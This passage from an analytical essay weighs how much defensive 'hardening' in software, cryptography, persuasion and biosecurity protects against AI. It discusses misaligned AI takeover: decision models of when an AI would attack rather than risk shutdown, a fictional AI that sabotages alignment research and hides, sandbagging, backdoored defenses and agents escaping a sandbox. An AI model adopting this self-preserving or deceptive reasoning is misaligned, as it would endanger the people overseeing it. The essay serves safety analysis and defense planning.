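VulnCheck reported a lower number of fixes, 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares this with another 4,866 flaws that maintainers knew about. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the difference between 217 and 629 to how fixes were counted. Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even the higher figure is only 12% of the reported flaws.

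Maintainers averaged about 90 fixes a month in Glasswing's first seven months. At that rate, they would need over four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no new ones arrived. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because more than half of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September and maintainers had little time to deal with them.

The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws assumed that the developer fixes every flaw it finds. Suppose the attacker and the developer each find 99% of the flaws. If the developer fixes all the flaws it finds, the attacker can expect about one usable flaw. If the developer fixes 90% of them, the attacker can expect about 11, and if it fixes only 12%, the attacker can expect about 87. When the developer fixes so few, better tools for finding flaws help the attacker far more than the developer.

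A shortage of people to check possible flaws slows both the services that report them and the projects that receive the reports. When Anthropic opened a free scanning service to open-source projects in October, it had been able to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some projects agreed to take unreviewed reports, so their own volunteers had to check them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, had published 34 of these reports by November. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen's own, much smaller service checks every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported.

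Companies that own their code and can pay people to fix it have done far better. Anthropic fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. This is awkward for d/acc, which favors open-source software that no company controls, because volunteers maintain much of that software and have gained the least from AI's ability to find flaws.

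Waiting has also become riskier, because other people's AIs can find the same flaw. The ledger had two duplicates in early September and 1,670 two months later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) therefore cuts the wait before Anthropic makes a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the 30-day deadline takes effect in 2027. The shorter deadlines will protect users if maintainers can meet them, but otherwise attackers will get the details before there is a fix.

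### Changing the locks on the internet

D/acc relies heavily on cryptography. Digital signatures protect the money on Ethereum and would keep the chips running under the soft pause. Zero-knowledge proofs are central to Buterin's plans for privacy. Quantum computers threaten many older methods, so governments and companies have begun to replace them with post-quantum ones, many of which use mathematical grids called lattices.

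On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 steps, while 2^n is about 10^301. These figures illustrate the growth rates and are not estimates of how many steps the attack takes.

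A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it was still confident in the standards.

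That same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of other, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography in use today. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) in The Record. Defenders therefore have to quickly replace old methods that may be weaker than they believed with new ones that an AI has just brought slightly closer to an attack. NIST had prepared for bad news about lattices by also approving a signature method that doesn't use them and, in 2025, choosing a backup for exchanging keys that relies on error-correcting codes.

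Post-quantum cryptography is a defense that people built before they needed it. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, when no quantum computer could break any encryption in use, and published its first standards in August 2024. By late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare reported that about half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key exchange.

That took nine years, and the last step went quickly because a few browser makers and network companies could change the software for nearly everyone. Signatures are taking longer. No such company controls a blockchain, so its developers have to agree on a new method, and the owners of existing accounts may have to move to it themselves.

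Keeping these discoveries unpublished is also in tension with d/acc's preference for openness. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Restricting access is sensible while people are still replacing the vulnerable systems, but it means two companies and the US government know about weaknesses that everyone else can only guess at.

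### Open and covert persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which matters because people gave up money rather than only changing their answers on a survey.

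Covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

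This result is reassuring about chatbots that covertly influence their users, but a one-point shift could still decide a close election if most voters used the same chatbot. The result also provides little evidence about an AI like Agent-5 in AI 2027, which wins officials over by being right about other things for months. To measure that kind of influence, researchers would have to test whether people gave a helpful AI more power over their decisions, not whether they changed their minds about a policy.

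Neither study gave people a protective AI like the analyzer Buterin describes, and no large published trial seems to have tested such an AI against a persuasive one. The nearest evidence is about correcting beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The experiment shows that AI can argue people out of false beliefs, but no other AI or person was arguing the other side.

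Community Notes, Buterin's main example of information defense, has a mixed record. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts of a misleading post fell by about 46% after a note appeared on it. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most sharing happened before the note appeared.

### Why nobody had a defense against AI psychosis

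Yudkowsky asked in July 2025 why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, so lack of warning doesn't explain it. Lack of technology doesn't fully explain it either, because Costello and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a chatbot could weaken even firmly held false beliefs. However, a psychotic delusion is an illness and probably much harder to shift.

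Press reports of such delusions multiplied in the spring of 2025. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had consulted more than 170 clinicians and reported that a new version of its model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations. This defense came about two years after the warning and some months after the harm became public. The company whose product was involved built it, rather than the independent guardian that Buterin has in mind.

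Post-quantum cryptography went better than the response to chatbot delusions, for reasons that may not apply to most dangers from AI. Mathematicians had known since 1994 how a quantum computer would break the older codes, so defenders could design new ones that resisted the attack. A government agency ran a competition to choose the new codes and set deadlines, and large companies paid to put the winners into use. For chatbot delusions, nobody was in charge of the response, had described the threat precisely or was willing to buy a solution. An unknown attack by a superintelligence would look more like the chatbot case, except that people might not get months to respond after the first victims.

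Yudkowsky's example is only one missing product, though, so it doesn't prove that defenders will always be late.

### Filters, lamps and sewage

Biological defense has the widest gap between what works in a test and what people have installed. In 2022, researchers tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that appears to be safe around people at the right dose. The lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98%, as much as replacing all the air in the room 184 times an hour would. In 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended only five air changes an hour, from ventilation and filters combined.

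Results in ordinary buildings are more modest. A randomized trial in four care homes in South Australia, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, compared periods with germicidal lamps on and off. Respiratory infections were about 9% less frequent with the lamps on, but the plausible range ran from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A second analysis, of weekly infections, found a clearer reduction of about 12%. Buterin guessed that cleaner air would cut transmission 4-fold, or by 75%. The trial doesn't refute his guess, because it used conventional lamps and residents could infect one another where the light didn't reach, but it suggests that reaching 75% would take far more equipment than a few lamps.

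Nobody seems to publish a count of buildings with air clean enough to stop an outbreak. ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, issued a standard for such air in 2023, but building owners generally don't have to meet it unless local law requires it. The CDC surveyed American public schools in early 2022, when concern about Covid was high and federal money was available. Only 28% used high-efficiency air filters in classrooms, and 39% had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems.

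Monitoring reaches more people than air cleaning does. The CDC's sewage testing covers roughly 40% of Americans, but it mostly looks for known viruses. Buterin wants sequencing that can detect new ones. In November 2024, Britain announced a plan that would move toward this by extending rapid sequencing for patients with severe respiratory infections from one London hospital trust to as many as 30 hospital sites.

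Coverage matters because monitors have to catch an outbreak while it is small. Suppose patients with a new disease go to hospitals at random across a country. If 5% of hospitals sequence every such patient, it takes 45 patients to have a 90% chance that at least one is sequenced. If 40% of hospitals do, it takes five. For an outbreak that doubles every three days, the wider coverage means people discover it about ten days earlier, when it is one-ninth the size.

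US government support for some biological defenses has recently weakened. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the CDC's sewage monitoring from about $125 million a year to $25 million, and the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to redesign for a new virus. At the time, AI companies were warning that their models might soon help amateurs make biological weapons.

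### A fair test against a superintelligence

Nearly all of this evidence concerns human attackers, or AI working for people, and only some of it carries over to a superintelligence. A correct proof still holds, and a filter still catches particles. But attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, partly because there are few skilled attackers and they need only a few flaws. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had used two. A misaligned AI running millions of copies could turn many more flaws into working attacks, so today's low rate of exploitation is little evidence of how safe the unfixed flaws would be.

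A fair test would use defenses as people have installed them, with missing updates and tired staff, rather than the best laboratory version. The attacker would be many copies of the strongest unreleased model, with safeguards off and several weeks to study the target. Testers would let it combine methods, such as fooling an employee and then exploiting a software flaw. They would repeat the test with defenders further and further behind the attacker.

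| Field | A test that people could run | A result that would favor defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The model attacks a sealed copy of a real hospital network | Break-ins become only slightly more common as the attacker's lead grows |
| Cryptography | Models attack smaller versions of the new standards | The cost of an attack keeps rising steeply with size |
| Persuasion | The model tries to gain authority over volunteers' decisions in a simulated ministry, and half of them have a protective AI from another developer | Protected volunteers keep control much more often, even against a newer model |
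| Biology | Testers add harmless genetic markers to sewage and harmless particles to indoor air, without warning the staff | Monitors find most markers within days, and ordinary buildings clear the particles quickly |

The biological test is the weakest because nobody can ethically let a model design a real attack. Testers would learn how well the sensors and filters work, but not whether a superintelligence could get around them. In the software test, the model might escape. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in 2026, so testers would need a much more secure one before removing a stronger model's safeguards.

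In some runs, the attacking model should first help build the defenses, with secret instructions to leave itself a way in. Otherwise the test would not address the critics' worry that defenders will get their tools from the AI they need protection from. Testers would also have to consider that a model might lose on purpose. It would be suspicious if a model attacked well in the early rounds but then did unexpectedly badly against the defenses its developer was about to rely on.

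## How much time hardening buys

Even excellent defenses might only delay a superintelligence that keeps getting stronger. A reader who commented on Nielsen's essay about existential risk called this the core limitation of d/acc, because imperfect defenses "only buy time". Buterin sees the leading AI's ability to overpower everyone else as a "knob" that people can turn, and partly reducing that ability could still be worthwhile if people gain enough time and use it well.

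### Three ways to gain time

Hardening raises the capability an AI needs to win. If a hospital fixes every flaw that today's best models can find, an attacker has to wait for a better model. Suppose such defenses mean that an AI has to be eight times as capable, by some suitable measure, to take over. That is three doublings, so people gain three years if capability doubles every year, but three months if it doubles every month.

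Hardening might also lead an AI to wait when it already has some chance of winning. An AI with a 60% chance might hold back until it has a 95% chance. People gain less from this kind of delay, because the AI decides when to act and can spend the time getting stronger.

Finally, hardening can make failed attacks visible. If filters and sewage monitoring stop an engineered virus after a hundred infections, investigators have samples to study and governments have a reason to act. A failed attack like this could gain more time than the filters themselves, for example by leading to a pause in AI development.

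An AI that decides to wait never makes the failed attempt that would have warned people. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a fictional case in which a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q does all of a company's software engineering in March 2028. It finds several security flaws in its data center but decides that none is worth the risk of getting caught, so it only sabotages some alignment research. Because there has been no major incident, company leaders and governments see no need to slow down. In December the company starts using CoCo-R, a stronger model that is also misaligned, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover.

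### When an AI would rather wait

Buterin expects the risk of even a partial failure to deter an AI that is already powerful. In a simple model of when this works, let p be the chance that an attack succeeds and q the chance that the AI gets what it wants without attacking now. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, it should attack whenever p is greater than q.

Suppose hardening cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5. An AI with a q of 0.6 would have attacked before but now prefers to wait. An AI with a q of 0.3 still attacks, but people now have a 50% chance of stopping it instead of 10%. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) made an early version of this argument, that an AI unsure of winning has less reason to fight as well as less chance of success.

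Deterrence therefore works best on an AI with a high q. An AI can have a high q because it expects to prevail without attacking. If officials follow its advice and give it more authority every year, it has little reason to risk an attack. The defenses Buterin argues for would then save people from a massacre, but the AI would keep its powerful position and people might still lose control. The other way to get a high q is for people to offer the AI a bargain it finds acceptable.

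If an AI knows that next year's filters and software updates will cut its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, it has a reason to attack this year. D/acc favors building defenses in the open, so an AI could probably see them coming. The danger of an early attack is smallest if people build the defenses while AIs are still too weak to attack.

The model also treats failure as no worse than getting nothing. In an essay on when an AI would try to seize power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts as separate factors how much the AI dislikes failing and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. Suppose failure is half as bad for the AI as success is good. At p = 0.5, an attack is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so even the AI with a q of 0.3 would be deterred. Failure might be this bad if investigators could learn from it how to find and retrain every other AI with the same goals.

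### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has a low q. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a reward r each period until people shut it down. If the chance of shutdown in each period is s, and the AI values each period's reward γ times as much as the previous one's, cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − s)). If the AI takes over, it loses C once and then receives r in every later period, so taking over is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

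With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward and taking over is worth 99, minus the cost. The AI should take over unless doing so costs more than about 49 periods of reward.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so hardening can make almost no difference. The table shows what happens if a takeover attempt can fail and leave the AI with no further reward, but carries no other penalty.

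| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating, in periods of reward | Chance of success above which the AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

If a period is a week, an AI with a 5% chance of being shut down each period lasts about 20 weeks on average. To deter it, defenders would have to keep its chance of success below 17%. For an AI that expected to last about two years, 51% would be low enough. Threatening to shut AIs down more readily could therefore make them more dangerous, unless the threat also reduced their chance of success.

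An early attack would be more likely to fail, and people might learn from it. But relying on failed attacks for warning is dangerous. If five successive models each attacked with a 20% chance of success, and people changed nothing in between, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%.

Developers could weaken the motive by storing retired models instead of deleting them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to do this with its publicly released models. Storing models might satisfy an AI that only wants to survive, but not one that wants influence.

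Very weak AIs probably wouldn't attack openly even if they expected to be replaced. Redwood Research considers AIs with less than a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Such an AI might write insecure code or do poor safety research, hoping that a successor with similar goals will benefit. Hardening does little to prevent this if the AI is helping to build the defenses.

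### How hardening makes bargains cheaper

People could raise q by paying an AI to cooperate, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates how much they might have to offer. A risk-neutral AI values twice as many resources exactly twice as much, so if it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Hardening that cut its chance from 90% to 50% would greatly reduce the payment, but the payment would still be absurdly large.

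A risk-averse AI values each extra dollar less than the last. *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the formula 1 − e^(−0.01w) for how much an AI values w dollars. An AI that valued money this way and had a 50% chance of taking over would cooperate for less than $400, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay.

But no payment is large enough if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that they will pay. If its chance of takeover is 90%, no deal is possible, but if hardening cuts that chance to 50%, a payment of about $180 is enough.

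The proposal depends on developers learning to make AIs risk-averse, which nobody has shown they can do reliably. Its supporters are cautiously optimistic, because even approximate risk aversion would help and because developers can easily check during training whether an AI chose the safer option. They accept that risk aversion would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win.

### What people would do with the time

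In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin responded to proposals to pause AI or lock it away by asking, "what are you buying time for?" He wanted to know how people would eventually make the transition to superintelligence, and whether humans would have a meaningful role afterwards.

Part of his own answer is more defense. He said in the interview that projects suited to a 50-year timeline are worth some effort even if powerful AI is five years away, because they give people something to do with any extra time. But if hardening only gains time for more hardening, the protection may not last. If each year of defensive work postpones the danger by six months, work during those six months postpones it by another three, and so on, which adds up to one extra year. People could stay ahead indefinitely only if each year of work postponed the danger by at least a year.

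Hardening is unlikely to gain the ten years or more that Kokotajlo wants for alignment, but even a modest delay could matter a lot if people used it to prepare an agreement. Alexander estimates that the chip monitoring Plan A relies on would take only one to two years to prepare. Governments could then use that monitoring to verify a much longer slowdown.

How much people could do during a delay would also depend on how hard they worked. If Buterin is right that a year in "wartime mode" is worth a hundred complacent ones, about four days of emergency work would achieve as much as an ordinary year, and when people became alarmed would matter much more than how long the delay lasted.

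Covid gives his claim mixed support. Companies developed powerful vaccines within a year, much faster than usual. But two years into the pandemic, most American public schools still weren't using high-efficiency filters in classrooms. An emergency seems to speed up invention much more than installation. People also have to notice the emergency first, and they may not if an AI waits quietly.

### Adaptation buffers

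For misuse, people can often see how much time they have to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people learn that the best AI models will have a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Once a leading model can help a beginner break into a power grid, much cheaper models will be able to do the same within a few years. Until then, power companies can improve their security and governments can plan for a blackout. Preparing for a biological threat could include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

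Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a model, and researchers can predict dangerous abilities earlier. She doesn't want governments to try to restrict an ability forever, because the ability keeps getting cheaper and they would have to watch more and more people.

Defenders now have little time to prepare, because open-weight models lag the best public ones by only months. Hospitals could install an urgent update in that time, but they couldn't replace all their old equipment, and open-source maintainers probably couldn't clear their existing backlog of reported flaws.

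*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) explains why adaptation is often slow. Someone has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works, then start again. Each round requires people to agree on the problem and institutions to have enough money and staff. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

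"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts responses by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. A hospital could hide its staff's contact details from scammers, train staff to recognize fraudulent emails and keep backup power for when an attack succeeds. The paper applies the same scheme to AIs that make important decisions. Governments could limit automation, require human oversight and remove harmful AIs from those roles, much as competition authorities break up companies. But removing a harmful AI works only while people still have the power to do it, so a plan for preventing takeover can't rely much on repairing the damage.

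Toner says her argument is not about AI takeover and is much less confident that adaptation would work there. One reason is that the buffer disappears. A terrorist has to wait for a dangerous model to spread, but a misaligned model has its abilities as soon as its developer trains it. Delaying its release doesn't help if it can act from inside the company. Predicting its abilities earlier still helps, because people can then prepare before the training run. People would also keep some buffer against weaker AIs that escaped or were stolen.

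### The costs of relying on defense

Successful defenses could make people overconfident. Nielsen expects the usual approach of fixing problems as they arise to work well for AI at first, so people who warn of catastrophe will keep seeming wrong. A sudden advance could then catch institutions unprepared. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Similarly, a government that had contained several AI-assisted cyberattacks might conclude that it could handle a superintelligence. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

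Hardening also costs money, some of which could have paid for alignment research. How serious this is depends on who pays. A building owner who buys air filters would probably never have funded alignment, but a charitable foundation might have to choose between the two. The scarcest resource may be people, and a researcher who can find subtle flaws in software might also be good at detecting deception in an AI. Funding both protection and prevention isn't unusual, though. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change instead of preventing it.

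Some defensive research also helps attackers. An AI that finds software flaws for developers can find them for criminals, and studying how a virus evades vaccines could show someone how to design a more dangerous one. Air filters and stockpiles of masks carry almost no such risk. If two projects would gain about the same amount of time, it makes sense to start with the one that helps attackers less.

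Hardening can also protect a misaligned AI, because a data center that nobody can hack is harder to take back from an AI that runs it. Developers would need a way to switch off the data center that doesn't depend on its software, such as a power supply that people control by hand.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Hardening helps most if takeoff is slow and the AI is only modestly superhuman. Defenders are then more likely to have anticipated nearly every attack, and a failed attack gives them time to improve their defenses. If AI advances slowly but eventually becomes vastly superhuman, early defenses could still gain years, which would help if people used them to work on alignment or reach an agreement.

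In a fast takeoff, the same defenses might gain months instead of years, even against a modestly superhuman AI, and less still if growth keeps speeding up. Toner doubts that people would do well if several new kinds of misuse, a geopolitical crisis and a possible loss of control all arrived within a few years.

Hardening helps least against an AI that is already vastly superhuman. Carlsmith points out that an AI that can take over easily, in many different ways, hardly has to consider failure. It can also avoid any method it dislikes by choosing another. Hardening that reduced its chance of success from 99.9% to 99% would deter it only if it was almost as sure of getting what it wanted peacefully.

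Even a short delay in a fast takeoff could be valuable, because AIs would be doing much of the research. If they worked fifty times as fast as people, they could do about twelve years of human work in three months. People could use the delay to install fixes and to study alignment much faster than they can today. But they would have to rely on the AIs' work without time to check most of it, and those AIs might be the ones they were trying to defend against.
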